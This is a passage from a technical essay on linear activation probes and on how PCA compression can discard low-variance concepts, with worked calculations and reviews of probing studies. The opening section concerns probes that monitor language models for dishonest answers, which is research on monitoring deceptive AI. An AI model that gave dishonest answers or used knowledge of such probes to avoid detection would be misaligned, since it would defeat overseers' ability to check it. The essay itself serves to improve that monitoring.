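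Often only one class is rare. Someone monitoring a model for dishonesty may have thousands of honest answers and three dishonest ones. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) asked whether the extra examples of the common class, the negatives, help. They trained linear, sparse autoencoder, attention and similarity-based probes to detect spam emails in Gemma 2 9B and dishonest answers in Llama 3.3 70B. They used either as many negatives as positives, or 1,750 negatives for spam and 340 for dishonesty.

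With 1 to 10 positives, the extra negatives raised the average AUC of the five best probes by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positives, they added 0.007 or less. We would expect a benefit of this kind from the algebra. If both classes have the same covariance $W$, the error in the estimated difference $d$ between their averages has covariance

$$W\left(\frac{1}{n_+} + \frac{1}{n_-}\right),$$

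where $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of positive and negative examples. With five of each, the factor in brackets is 0.4. With five positives and 1,750 negatives it is 0.2, the same as with ten of each. Beyond that point only more positives can reduce it much, although extra negatives still improve the estimate of $W$.

Tyagi and Heimersheim also used a language model to write more spam based on the real examples. Doubling the number of spam examples this way helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but multiplying it by 10 or 20 made the probes worse, apparently because they began to learn the style of the generated emails.

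Their results come from favourable conditions, because they kept only emails that the model classified correctly and questions it could answer correctly. When they tested the spam probes on text messages, the benefit of extra negatives mostly disappeared. With 1 to 10 positives, extra negatives raised AUC by 0.012 but lowered the share of spam caught at a 1 percent false alarm rate by 0.031.

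## Why keeping the largest principal components can discard a concept

Shortening the activation vectors with PCA gives a probe fewer weights to fit, which helps when labelled examples are scarce. But PCA keeps the directions along which activations vary most, and the class averages may not differ much along those directions relative to the spread within each class. A short calculation gives the separation that remains after PCA drops the low-variance directions.

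### The separation that remains

PCA ranks directions by total variance, which includes both the spread within each class and the gap between the classes. If a share $p$ of the examples belongs to one class, the total covariance matrix is

$$T = W + p(1-p)\,dd^\top,$$

where $W$ is the within-class covariance and $d$ is the difference between the class averages, as before.

Let $u_j$ be the direction of the $j$-th principal component and $v_j$ the total variance along it. The class averages differ by $u_j^\top d$ along this component. For the first $k$ components, define

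$$S_k = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{(u_j^\top d)^2}{v_j}.$$

This is not yet the squared separation, because $v_j$ includes the gap between the classes as well as the noise. To remove the gap, let $V$ be the diagonal matrix with entries $v_1, \dots, v_k$, and let $d_k$ be the list of differences $u_j^\top d$. Along the components we keep, the within-class covariance is $V - p(1-p)\,d_k d_k^\top$. The Sherman–Morrison formula, a standard rule for inverting a matrix of this form, gives the squared separation of the best linear probe:

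$$D_k^2 = S_k + \frac{p(1-p)S_k^2}{1 - p(1-p)S_k} = \frac{S_k}{1 - p(1-p)S_k}.$$

Each component adds $(u_j^\top d)^2 / v_j$ to $S_k$. This term is never negative, so dropping a component can't improve the best possible probe. A larger variance $v_j$ moves a component up PCA's ranking, but it reduces the amount that a given class difference adds to $S_k$.

*On Using Principal Components before Separating a Mixture* (Chang, 1983) relates class separation to any subset of principal components and proves that components with larger variance do not necessarily contain more of the separation. In one generated dataset, the separation was concentrated in the components with the largest and smallest variances.

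### Most of the variance, none of the concept

Suppose a layer has two coordinates with independent noise. The within-class variance is 100 on the first and 1 on the second. The means of two equally common classes differ by 4 on the second coordinate and not at all on the first. The principal components are then the two coordinates.

| Component | Total variance | Class difference | Contribution to $S$ |
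|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 1 + 16/4 = 5 | 4 | 16/5 = 3.2 |

The first component has 100/105 of the variance, or 95 percent. If we keep only that component, $D$ is 0 and the probe is at chance. If we keep both, $D^2 = 3.2/(1 - 0.8) = 16$, so $D$ is 4 and accuracy is about 98 percent. The concept would become the first component only if the classes were almost 20 within-class spreads apart, which is far more than a probe needs.

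How common the concept is also matters. If only 1 percent of examples belonged to the positive class, the second coordinate's total variance would be 1.16 instead of 5. Suppose the layer had 50 further directions with a variance of 2 each. The concept would rank above all of them with balanced classes, but below all of them in ordinary text where the concept is rare. A researcher who fitted PCA to that text and kept 50 components would lose the concept.

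PCA can also discard a direction that is useful only for cancelling noise. In the earlier suppressor example, subtracting most of neuron B from neuron A raised accuracy from 69 to 87 percent. The first principal component of these two neurons is roughly their sum. It has 90 percent of the variance but gives only 61 percent accuracy, worse than neuron A alone.

### Standardising and whitening

A common remedy is to standardise the coordinates by dividing each by its standard deviation over all the examples. This can change which directions PCA finds. It doesn't affect how well the best linear probe on all the coordinates performs, since the probe can rescale its weights to match.

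In the two-coordinate example, standardising gives both coordinates a variance of 1. Any chance correlation between them in the sample then puts the principal components on the diagonals, halfway between the coordinates. Keeping one component gives 79 percent accuracy, which is better than 50 percent but well below 98 percent. If the original layer had been rotated by 45 degrees, standardising would not have helped, because both coordinates would have had a variance of 52.5, and dividing both by the same number does not change the directions of the components.

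Whether standardising helps also depends on whether a concept is in one neuron or spread over many. In one of the two 100-neuron layers from earlier, every neuron shifts by 0.4, while in the other a single neuron shifts by 4. Before standardising, the first component in both layers is the class difference. Its variance is 5, against 1 for every other component, so it is enough on its own for 98 percent accuracy.

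After standardising, this is still true of the hundred weak neurons, because they vary together whenever the class changes. In the other layer, the strong neuron's variance falls to 1, like every other neuron's, so PCA does not favour it and chance correlations determine the components. Keeping 10 of the 100 components typically gives an accuracy of only about 62 percent.

Researchers standardise despite this risk because a few coordinates with huge values can dominate the first components. Suppose one of 1,000 coordinates has a standard deviation of 200 and the others have a standard deviation of about 1. The first component has almost 98 percent of the variance, so the common rule of keeping enough components to reach 95 percent would keep only that one. This is realistic for language models. Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that one component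 held 70 to 99.9 percent of the variance in middle layers.

Whitening goes further than standardising by rescaling every principal component to a variance of 1. PCA can't rank the components after whitening because they all have the same variance, and whitening only the components we kept can't recover the ones we dropped. Whitening does affect probes trained with a penalty on large weights, because they need a large weight to read a low-variance direction and whitening removes that need. But it also amplifies directions that contain only noise.

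### Features that a network learns equally well

So far we have assumed that the concept has low variance. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, show that training can produce this low variance even for a feature the network computes perfectly. They trained small networks on lists of 32 binary inputs to output two independent features. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd.

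The networks learned both features perfectly on held-out inputs. The network had to classify each feature the same way, with a weighted sum of the last layer before the output, yet the easy feature accounted for far more of that layer's variance. A follow-up, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), reports that the easy feature accounted for over 50 percent of the variance and the hard one for about 5 percent.

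When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the top two principal components of one network, its accuracy was perfect on the easy feature but at chance on the hard one, where it stayed until they kept at least four components. Dropping the top components instead reduced accuracy more on the easy feature. When they trained networks on additional easy features, the hard one moved to later and later components, so keeping a fixed number of components never guarantees that the hard feature is retained.

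Easy features account for more variance partly because networks learn them first, and that variance keeps growing long after the features are learned. Training a network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap in variance but did not close it. A network can also compute a hard feature in several different ways, which spreads the related variance over more directions.

In datasets where one feature was present in half of the examples and another of equal difficulty in a tenth, the rarer feature also accounted for less variance. The researchers suggest that this is because frequent features get more training updates. However, some of the difference follows directly from how often each feature occurs. If a feature is present in a fraction $p$ of the examples, the gap between the class means contributes $p(1-p)$ times its squared length to the total variance. This factor is 0.25 for the common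 feature and 0.09 for the rare one.

The network used the hard feature despite its low variance. The researchers added or subtracted the difference between the average activations with and without a feature. This changed the network's answer about that feature for every input, and affected its answer about the other feature only when the shift was extremely large. A smaller shift was enough for the hard feature, as we would expect if the output layer gives more weight to the low-variance direction.

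Variance is an unreliable guide to a feature's importance, but harder features don't always have less of it. Residual image networks trained on pictures of single objects gave more variance to shape than to colour, although they learned colour faster. Some networks trained with both dropout and the Adam algorithm gave slightly more variance to the hard feature.

### What a probe can read from random features

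A probe can succeed on a low-variance concept even when training did not put the concept in the network. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) proves that a linear probe can accurately read a large class of variables from a wide enough layer of random features.

Suppose each coordinate is a randomly drawn nonlinear function of the input. Many smooth variables equal a weighted average over all the functions we could have drawn. A probe can approximate that average by applying the same weights to the $m$ functions we drew, with an expected squared error that shrinks in proportion to $1/m$. Good weights therefore exist, but a researcher may not be able to find them from a small number of labelled examples.

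Kutluozen and colleagues reverse the probe to distinguish a layer organised around some variables from one that merely allows them to be read. They predict the whole activation vector from the variables and call the share of its variance explained this way reverse predictivity. Suppose a layer has two coordinates that hold the variables exactly and 98 unrelated coordinates, each with the same variance as those two. An ordinary probe has an R-squared of 1, but the reverse R-squared is 0.02.

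Reverse predictivity also has a ceiling, because a linear function of $r$ variables can't explain more variance than the first $r$ principal components contain. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore report the score as a share of this ceiling too. They also measure how much of the leading components the variables explain after whitening, and whether a probe still works on a different kind of data.

They first tested these measures on a simulation with two known variables. They passed the variables through 256 fixed random cosine functions and then through a small ReLU network, which they either left random or trained to recover the variables. Some of the trained networks had weight decay, which penalises large weights. With 1,024 features, a linear probe recovered the variables almost perfectly in every case:

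| Network | Probe R-squared | Reverse R-squared |
|---|---|---|
| Trained, with weight decay | 1.000 | 0.9935 |
| Trained, without weight decay | 1.000 | 0.7841 |
| Random | about 1 | about 0.2 |

The researchers had expected weight decay to help because reading a low-variance direction takes large output weights, and penalising those weights pushes the variables towards high-variance directions. With weight decay, the first two components accounted for 99.57 percent of the variance and held both variables, so discarding the other 1,022 would lose almost nothing. In the random network, the first two components accounted for about 25 percent of the variance, and a plot of them showed the square of possible values folded over on itself. PCA would therefore have very different effects on the three networks, even though a probe would give similar results on all of them.

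Kutluozen and colleagues then tested image models on drawings of four people and two animals. They drew 10,000 scenes in each of two styles and probed the models for 12 position coordinates. The table compares some of the trained models with randomly initialised copies. DINOv3 is a family of models from Meta that learn from images without labels.

| Model | Probe R-squared, trained / random | Reverse R-squared, trained / random | Share of ceiling, trained / random |
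|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, small | 0.86 / 0.45 | 0.257 / 0.023 | 0.38 / 0.04 |
| DINOv3, base | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.188 / 0.023 | 0.31 / 0.04 |
| DINOv3, large | 0.91 / 0.74 | 0.169 / 0.024 | 0.26 / 0.05 |
| CLIP | 0.87 / 0.45 | 0.174 / 0.020 | 0.27 / 0.04 |

At these widths, from 384 to 1,024 coordinates, random features did not match trained ones even on the ordinary probe. Training increased reverse predictivity much more than probe accuracy. Standardising the coordinates hardly changed the result. Even so, positions accounted for at most about a quarter of the variance in the models shown. They accounted for less in the larger DINOv3 models, although probes decoded them slightly better there.

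After training, the position information was also in higher-ranked principal components. In one drawing style, the first 17 components of the base DINOv3 model held 90 percent of the variance that the positions could predict, compared with the first 55 to 59 in random copies. The probes partly transferred between the two drawing styles. Using averages over image patches, the correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 within a style to 0.65 across styles in the trained model, and from 0.51 to 0.23 in a random copy.

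Photographs of faces gave similar results. Forty labelled attributes reached 28 to 36 percent of the ceiling in trained models and 7 to 11 percent in random ones. But on simpler synthetic images, random models sometimes scored higher. On dSprites, a set of plain shapes, the base DINOv3 model had a reverse R-squared of 0.09 and its random copies averaged 0.61, although a probe worked better on the trained model. When an image contains one object on a plain background, the object's position and size account for much of the variation in the pixels, and a random network can preserve that variation without training.

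A low reverse score is also weak evidence that a model doesn't represent a concept. If a model represented a thousand independent variables with equal variance, each could account for only 0.1 percent of the total. Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that the measure undercounts variables that lie on low-variance or overlapping directions, or that the model represents along a curve. The score is a better guide to whether PCA will keep a concept than to whether the model represents or uses it. For example, the hard feature in Lampinen and colleagues' networks accounted for little variance, yet the networks used it.

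### Random projection and reductions that use labels

High-variance directions can be the wrong ones to keep, so we might choose directions at random instead. A random projection replaces the activation vector with $k$ randomly weighted sums of its coordinates. The weights don't depend on the data, so high variance along an irrelevant direction can't affect them.

Dasgupta (2013), in *Experiments with Random Projection*, compared random projection with PCA on five clusters of points in 100 dimensions. Each cluster's longest axis was 1,000 times as long as its shortest. After a reduction to 10 dimensions, random projection preserved the separation between the clusters, but PCA collapsed them almost into one because it kept the directions in which individual clusters were long rather than those that separated them.

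This result does not transfer directly to probes, because Dasgupta measured separation as the distance between cluster centres divided by a cluster's overall radius, which grows with the number of dimensions. Two round clusters with a score of 1 in 100 dimensions have centres 10 within-class spreads apart. After a random projection to 20 dimensions, they still score about 1, but their centres are only 4.5 spreads apart. A probe can still tell them apart with 99 percent accuracy because they started so far apart.

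Activations with and without a concept usually start much closer together. If the noise is equal in every direction, a random projection from $n$ dimensions to $k$ keeps, on average, $k/n$ of the squared separation $D^2$. For a concept with a separation of 4 in 4,096 dimensions, randomly projecting to 50 leaves a separation of about 0.44 and an accuracy of 59 percent, while PCA could keep all of the separation or none of it.

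Dasgupta describes the same trade-off. Random projection loses separation gradually as the number of dimensions falls, while PCA can do much better or fail abruptly. On real data the difference may be small. *Compressive classification and the rare eclipse problem* (2014) reports that the two methods perform similarly on hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths of light.

Using the labels to choose directions avoids the problem in principle. The textbook *Machine Learning* (2018) warns that PCA can be a highly suboptimal first step for labelled data and recommends linear discriminant analysis, which looks for directions that separate the classes. For two classes, this means projecting the data onto $W^{-1}d$, which preserves all of $D$ but again requires estimating $W$, which is difficult.

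Projecting onto $d$ itself is easier because it requires only the class averages. It gives the full 98 percent in the two-coordinate example, but 69 percent in the suppressor example, where it keeps only neuron A. A third option is to compute the principal components as usual and rank them by $(u_j^\top d)^2/v_j$ instead of $v_j$.

Using labels to choose directions can lead to overfitting, just as choosing the best single neuron can, so researchers have to keep the test examples out of this step too. Suppose we give 200 examples random labels and select the 50 coordinates, out of 4,096 independent ones, whose averages differ most between the two groups. A readout from those 50 would classify the same 200 examples with about 92 percent accuracy and new examples with 50 percent. PCA can't overfit the labels in this way because it doesn't use them to choose directions.

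### When compression helps

PCA is most useful when there are few labelled examples, many dimensions, and a concept that lies mostly in the leading components. For example, take a layer with 4,096 components and a total separation of 4. As in the earlier calculation for dense probes, suppose we know the noise along each component and need to estimate only the class differences. We can often learn the components and their variances from unlabelled activations, which are easy to collect. The table compares a probe on all 4,096 components with a probe on the first 50, when those 50 contain either all of $D^2$ or a quarter of it.

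| Examples per class | All 4,096 components | First 50, with all of $D^2$ | First 50, with a quarter of $D^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 65% | 96% | 75% |
| 100 | 79% | 97% | 81% |
| 500 | 92% | 98% | 84% |
| 5,000 | 97% | 98% | 84% |

With 20 examples per class, compression helps even if it discards three-quarters of the squared separation, because it removes so much estimation error. With 500 per class, the full probe is better unless the leading components contain most of the concept. Beyond 500, more labeled examples barely help the compressed probe in the last column, since they can't restore what PCA removed.

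*Principal component analysis based clustering for high-dimension, low-sample-size data* (2015) analysed 12,582 gene measurements from 44 leukaemia samples of two types. The sign of the second component separated the two types perfectly, so keeping the first two components would have preserved the distinction, but keeping only the first could have lost it.

In language models, keeping only the largest components can preserve a concept or discard it. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) reports that 64 components were enough for its simplest probes, while *Fresh in memory* (2025) found that low-variance directions held a readable signal of how recently a model had seen its training data.

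Small samples also make the components unreliable. *The High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Principal Component Regression* (2024) points out that when there are many dimensions, a sample's components don't converge to those of the whole population. It still finds PCA particularly useful when the data have a hidden low-dimensional structure.

### A hard cut or gradual shrinkage

Ridge regression, which Gurnee and Tegmark used for their linear probes, is an alternative to dropping components. Its penalty on large weights reduces the influence of low-variance components without removing them. Compared with an unpenalised fit, each method multiplies the weight on a component with variance $v$ by a different factor:

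$$\text{PCA: } 1 \text{ if } v > \rho,\ \text{otherwise } 0; \qquad \text{ridge: } \frac{v}{v+\lambda}.$$

The researcher chooses the cut-off $\rho$ or the penalty $\lambda$. In the two-coordinate example, the components have variances of 100 and 5. With $\lambda = 5$, ridge multiplies their weights by 0.95 and 0.5. The probe still uses the second component, and halving its weight doesn't change which examples fall on each side of the midpoint, so accuracy stays at 98 percent. A PCA cut-off between 5 and 100 removes that component and reduces accuracy to 50 percent.

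Ridge can lose accuracy when the useful direction combines several components. In the suppressor example, a penalty of $\lambda = 1$ lowers accuracy from 87 to 79 percent. As the penalty grows further, the probe's direction approaches $d$ and accuracy falls towards 69 percent, which is still better than the 61 percent from keeping only the first component.

The same ridge penalty can affect layers very differently if their variance differs. Kutluozen and colleagues found that the activations of randomly initialised DINOv3 models had 14 to 29 times less total variance than those of the trained model. With a fixed penalty, probes on a random model had an R-squared of 0.33. When the researchers chose the penalty by cross-validation, the R-squared doubled to 0.66.

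Stopping a probe's training early has an effect similar to ridge. Gradient descent, which improves the weights in small steps, fits high-variance components first. With variances of 100 and 5 and a step size of 0.005, ten steps fit 99.9 percent of the weight on the first component and only 22 percent on the second. A probe can therefore miss a low-variance concept even without PCA.

Ridge does better in these examples, but the general theory favours PCA when the cut-off is well chosen. *A Risk Comparison of Ordinary Least Squares vs Ridge Regression* (Dhillon, Foster and colleagues, 2011) proved that the expected error of regression after PCA is at most four times that of ridge. *Principal Component Regression Dominates all Monotone Spectral Filters for Linear Regression* (Kim, Fu and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to every method that shrinks lower-variance components at least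 as much as higher-variance ones, including ridge and gradient descent. For Gaussian data with a limited signal-to-noise ratio, the error of PCA with the best cut-off is at most a constant factor times that of any of these methods. On some problems, PCA's error is smaller by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of examples.

PCA has this advantage when the useful components have high variance and are followed by a long tail of noise. Ridge needs a large penalty to suppress the tail, and that penalty also shrinks the useful components. PCA can remove the tail without shrinking the rest.

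The theorem is consistent with the two-coordinate example, because the best cut-off there keeps both components. The theorem's guarantee does not cover a cut-off chosen in advance, such as 50 components or 95 percent of the variance. Researchers can reduce the risk of discarding a concept by using validation data to choose the number of components, with the full set as an option.

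## What compression has done to probe accuracy in experiments

Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes on 113 tasks and found that logistic regression on all the coordinates, with a penalty on squared weights, performed best most often. For the PCA probe, they used validation data to choose one of ten component counts for each task, then fitted a logistic regression with no penalty. Choosing how many components to keep for each task therefore had no general advantage over the gradual shrinkage produced by the penalty.

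A count of wins doesn't show how much accuracy PCA lost, since a method can win a task by a thousandth of a point. The cut-off also affected both how much information the probe received and how easily it could overfit. The layer has 3,584 coordinates and the training sets had at most 1,024 examples, so an unpenalised probe on all the components could fit the training labels perfectly. The PCA version could limit this overfitting only by dropping components. A small number of components could therefore score best on validation data even when the dropped ones were informative. Adding a penalty to the probe on the remaining components would separate the two effects.

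Other studies measured how a readout's score changes with the number of components. A dozen were enough in one case but recovered only half the score in another.

### Places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark projected Llama-2 activations, which have 4,096 to 8,192 coordinates, onto the k largest principal components and fitted new linear probes for place and time. They scored each probe by R-squared and by Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on whether the predictions are in the right order. The rank correlation rose much faster with k than R-squared did.

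They take this gap as further evidence that the models represent space and time explicitly. In their view, these features must have enough variance to appear in the top dozen components, and the probe needs the later components to convert the model's own coordinates into degrees and dates.

However, part of the gap between rank correlation and R-squared comes from how they are calculated. The R-squared of a least-squares fit is the square of the ordinary correlation between predictions and true values, and the rank correlation is usually close to the ordinary one. On world places, the full probe for the largest model had an R-squared of 0.911, or a correlation of about 0.95. If compression halved R-squared, the correlation would still be about 0.67, or 71 percent of its full value. It would be fairer to compare the rank correlation with the square root of R-squared. Only the gap that remained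 would suggest that the probe had learned the order before the values.

R-squared is still the more useful score for judging compression, because the R-squared of a least-squares probe on several principal components is the sum of their separate values. Since the components are uncorrelated, this is exact on the data used to fit the probe, and it is approximate on new data. A slow rise therefore means that many components each hold a small share of the information about location or date. The top dozen components hold some of that information, but keeping only those would lose a good deal of it.

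Gurnee and Tegmark also found that the first few components grouped the names by type rather than by location. The world dataset, for example, mixes towns, natural features and buildings. Type accounts for a lot of the variance but is only weakly related to latitude, so PCA ranks it first and a probe needs later components to predict latitude.

The type of work can matter for dates, though. When the researchers trained a release-date probe without one type, such as books, and tested it on that type, the average error in the largest model rose from 0.159 to 0.271 (random guessing scores 0.5). The rank correlation stayed high, so the probe still put the works in roughly the right order but at the wrong dates. The researchers attribute this to the types being unevenly spread over time. This result shows correct order with incorrect values more clearly than the compression curves do.

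### A concept in tenth place

Whether a fixed cut-off keeps a concept depends on the concept's rank among the components. Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, studied a transformer that works out the direction of neutrinos from flashes of light in Antarctic ice. The model summarises each event in 256 coordinates. The tenth component PCA found in them combined an event's brightness with how few doubtful signals it contained, so keeping only the first five components would discard it.

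The concept's variance was a poor guide to whether the model used it. Removing a sparse autoencoder feature for bright, clean events increased the error in the predicted direction by only 0.034 degrees, compared with 0.024 degrees for removing unrelated features that were active about as often. But when the researchers trained a second output to predict the size of this error, that output did depend on the feature, so a vector can hold information that only some outputs use.

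### A model of brain activity

In *State of Mind*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) give more complete figures for Spectator, a model that predicts brain activity. They used brain scans of four people watching the television series *Friends* and several films. The scans measured activity in 1,000 regions about every 1.5 seconds. Spectator summarises the last three minutes of scans in 2,048 numbers and predicts how those numbers will change as the film continues. A linear probe then translates these numbers into activity in each region.

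The researchers scored the probe by the share of variance it explained in three tests:

- Forecast: activity over the next minute, with no new scans;
- Updating: the same, but with four new scans during the minute;
- State: the difference between one person's responses to two viewings of the same film, which cancels whatever the film alone determines.

For the compression test, they left Spectator unchanged and fitted a new probe to the largest k components of its predicted states.

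| Test | Score with all 2,048 | Components for half of it | For 80% | For 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 16.0% | 12 | 48 | 96 |
| State | 5.5% | 12 | 48 | 128 |

Updating scored 20.3 percent with all the dimensions. It recovered 84 percent of that score with 64 components and 96 percent with 256.

Wei and colleagues conclude that the information is concentrated in about a hundred directions out of 2,048. Keeping only 12 components would lose half of the score, and keeping 48 would lose a fifth. The loss is gradual partly because the probe has to predict activity in 1,000 regions, which involves many directions, so each extra component recovers a little more of the score. A yes-or-no concept, by contrast, can lie along one direction that PCA either keeps or drops.

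Wei and colleagues also tried random subspaces. In predicting brain activity on the State test, 32 random dimensions scored 1.5 percent, while the 32 highest-variance components scored 4.0 percent.

The random score is also about 17 times what it would be if the state varied equally in all 2,048 directions. In that case, 32 random directions would be expected to recover 32/2,048 of the full score, which is a score of about 0.09 percent. The actual score is probably higher because the state varies mostly along far fewer directions, so each random weighted sum picks up some of that variation. A retraining result supports this explanation, since a version of Spectator with half as many dimensions scored only 0.2 points lower on both Forecast and State.

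### Ten classes in nine directions

Compression does the least harm when a network was trained on the same labels that the readout has to predict. Yadav (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested this with classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. Yadav took the activations just before the output layer, rebuilt them from their largest components, and measured the classifier's accuracy, apparently with each network's own output layer instead of a new probe. One network, ResNet18, has 512 coordinates at this point and was 86.84 percent accurate without compression.

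| Components kept | Share of variance | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 99% | −0.03 |
| 16 | 95% | −0.02 |
| 9 | 90% | −0.05 |
| 8 | 80% | −3.02 |
| 7 | 70% | −5.18 |

Keeping 95 percent of the variance gave similar results in two other networks. ResNet34 lost 0.06 points with 14 components, and DenseNet121 gained 0.02 with 15.

Probe accuracy probably drops suddenly between nine and eight components because the averages of ten classes span at most nine dimensions, just as three points always lie in a plane. Training pushes images of the same class together and moves the class averages apart, so most of the variance ends up in those nine dimensions. The variance figures fit this explanation, since the eighth and ninth components each add roughly 10 percent, while the next seven together add only about 5.

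Yadav also computed each layer's effective dimension,

$$\frac{\left(\sum_j v_j\right)^2}{\sum_j v_j^2},$$

where $v_j$ is the variance of component $j$. The result equals the number of components when all of them have the same variance, and approaches 1 when a single component dominates. It was 9.8 for ResNet18, 9.2 for ResNet34 and 10.0 for DenseNet121, all close to nine.

Yadav concludes that most of the dimensions are uninformative noise that researchers can safely remove. The experiment supports this only for the ten classes. The discarded components could still hold the colour of the background or the angle of an aeroplane, since removing that information would not necessarily lower the measured accuracy. Someone who discarded the same components before probing the layer for either property could lose the information they needed.

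### Rhetorical questions and the mean-difference probe

*Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* tested whether probes on Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B could distinguish rhetorical questions on social media from real requests for information. The researchers used PCA to reduce each activation vector to 64 components before fitting most of their probes. When they compared results with and without PCA, AUC differed by less than one percentage point.

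But they made this comparison only for mean-difference probes, which weight the activations by the difference $d$ between the class averages. They then also used 64 components for logistic regression and a linear support vector machine. Losing low-variance components affects mean-difference probes much less than it affects the other two, so this comparison is a poor test of what compression does to those.

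The reason is in the weights. Let $\delta_j$ be the difference between the class averages along component $j$, and $v_j$ the variance along it, as before. A mean-difference probe gives the component a weight of $\delta_j$, while the best linear probe gives it a weight proportional to $\delta_j / v_j$. The component's contribution to the variance of the probe's output is the squared weight times $v_j$:

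$$\text{mean difference: } \delta_j^2\, v_j, \qquad \text{best linear probe: } \frac{\delta_j^2}{v_j}.$$

Suppose two components have the same class difference but variances of 100 and 1. The low-variance component contributes a hundredth as much as the other in the mean-difference probe, but a hundred times as much in the best linear probe. PCA removes low-variance components, which contribute little to the mean-difference probe but which the best linear probe may depend on.

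This example shows how misleading the check can be. A layer has two coordinates with independent noise, whose variance is 100 on the first and 1 on the second. Two equally common classes have averages that differ by 10 on the first coordinate and 4 on the second. We keep only the first principal component.

| Probe | Both components | First component only |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 72% | 70% |
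| Best linear probe | 98% | 70% |

Compression lowers the mean-difference probe's accuracy by 2 points and the best linear probe's by 28. A mean-difference probe can also fail badly after PCA if nearly all of $d$ lies in the discarded components. A large drop in its accuracy is therefore a warning, but other probes may lose much more accuracy even when its drop is small.

The researchers' other argument was that components after the 64th should add little beyond noise, because the 64th had well below 1 percent of the total variance and every later one has less. But a large model has thousands of later components. If 5,000 of them averaged 0.01 percent each, together they would hold half of the variance. Even a tiny share of the variance can be enough to separate two classes.

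The 64 components held a strong signal. After compression, logistic regression reached an AUC of about 0.85 to 0.9 on questions from Twitter and 0.8 to 0.85 on questions from Reddit. The Reddit dataset had only 384 training questions, and with so few examples PCA may well have improved the trained probes. The results don't establish that 64 components were too few, or how much more signal the trained probes could have found in the full vectors.

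Compression may also have affected the paper's main conclusion, that different directions capture different kinds of rhetorical question. The researchers fitted PCA separately to the Twitter and Reddit data, trained a probe on each, and converted both probes back to the original coordinates. The cosine similarity between the probes was only about 0.2 to 0.4. But a converted probe has zero weight outside its own 64 components, and the leading components of the two datasets were mostly not aligned. Projecting a single shared rhetorical direction onto these different sets of components could therefore produce dissimilar probes. The paper's evidence from individual examples is less affected, because the researchers read the top-ranked questions and found that the probes favoured different kinds.

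### One component with almost all the variance

The share of variance that PCA keeps can be especially misleading in language models because a few residual coordinates have huge values. These massive activations occur at only a few tokens and are often nearly the same regardless of the text. Delisle and Tan measured how much of a middle layer's variance these activations put into the first principal component, and how much of the remaining variance the next 64 components failed to capture.

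| Model | First component's share of variance | Share of the rest missing after 64 more |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 54% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 69% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 59% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 52% |

The rule of keeping 95 percent of the variance would keep only one component in five of the nine models for which exact shares on test text were reported. In Qwen-2.5-7B, 65 components hold more than 99.9 percent of the variance but still miss over half of the variance outside the first component. The percentage of total variance kept is therefore almost useless for judging how much of the ordinary variation between tokens remains.

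The first component's share of the variance depends on the layer and on which tokens go into PCA. In Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out the first token of each text reduced that share from 97 percent to 3 percent. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the same change left it at 99.7 percent, because massive activations also occur at other positions. In Pythia-1.4B, the share was 93 to 94 percent in two earlier layers and 11 percent in the last one. If a probe reads only the final token of a sentence, its inputs may never include a massive activation, but the first component of a PCA fitted to every token would still capture them.

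Delisle and Tan also tested whether removing the first component affects probes. They trained one set of sparse autoencoders on ordinary activations and another on activations with that component removed. From each autoencoder they took the 20 features most informative about a set of labels and fitted a logistic regression to them. The four tasks covered the sentiment of film reviews, the topics of news stories, the favourability of Amazon reviews, and emotions.

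Averaged over the four tasks, accuracy differed by less than one percentage point in every model. On individual tasks, the change ranged from a loss of 2.44 points to a gain of 3.13. So a direction with up to 99.9 percent of the variance made little difference to these probes, contrary to the assumption behind a variance cut-off that directions with more variance matter more. The evidence is indirect, because retraining an autoencoder also changes its other features.

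### How to check a compressed probe

Anyone with labelled activations can test what PCA does to a particular probe:

1. Divide the examples into training, validation and test sets. Fit PCA to the training activations only, using the same layer and token positions that the probe will read.
2. Fit linear probes to the first 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on components, up to the largest number available. Choose the penalty for each with the validation set.
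3. Fit a probe to all the original coordinates, and choose its penalty in the same way.
4. Repeat the second step with random projections of the same sizes, and average over several draws.
5. Fit probes to the components that each cut-off would discard. If the first component dominates the variance, also test it alone and test everything except it.

Fitting PCA to the test examples can make compression look safer than it is, even though PCA can't overfit the labels. PCA fitted to 384 training examples has at most 383 components, which together reproduce the training activations exactly. New examples also vary in directions that the training set didn't contain. If PCA is fitted to the test examples too, it preserves some of their extra variation, which it would miss in later examples.

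Comparing the compressed probe with a penalised probe trained on the full activations shows whether compression helps. If the full probe is more accurate, PCA has hurt accuracy more by removing information than it has helped by reducing estimation error. If the compressed probe is more accurate, the reason may only be that labels are scarce, so it is worth repeating the comparison with a quarter and a half of the training examples. If the full probe's disadvantage shrinks quickly as examples are added, it will probably become more accurate than the compressed one with more labels.

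Comparing PCA with random projections shows whether a probe scores well because PCA keeps high-variance directions. If 50 principal components do far better than 50 random projections, the concept lies mostly in high-variance directions, as brain activity did in Spectator's states. If the two do equally well, the choice of components matters little. If the random projections do better, PCA is probably discarding the concept.

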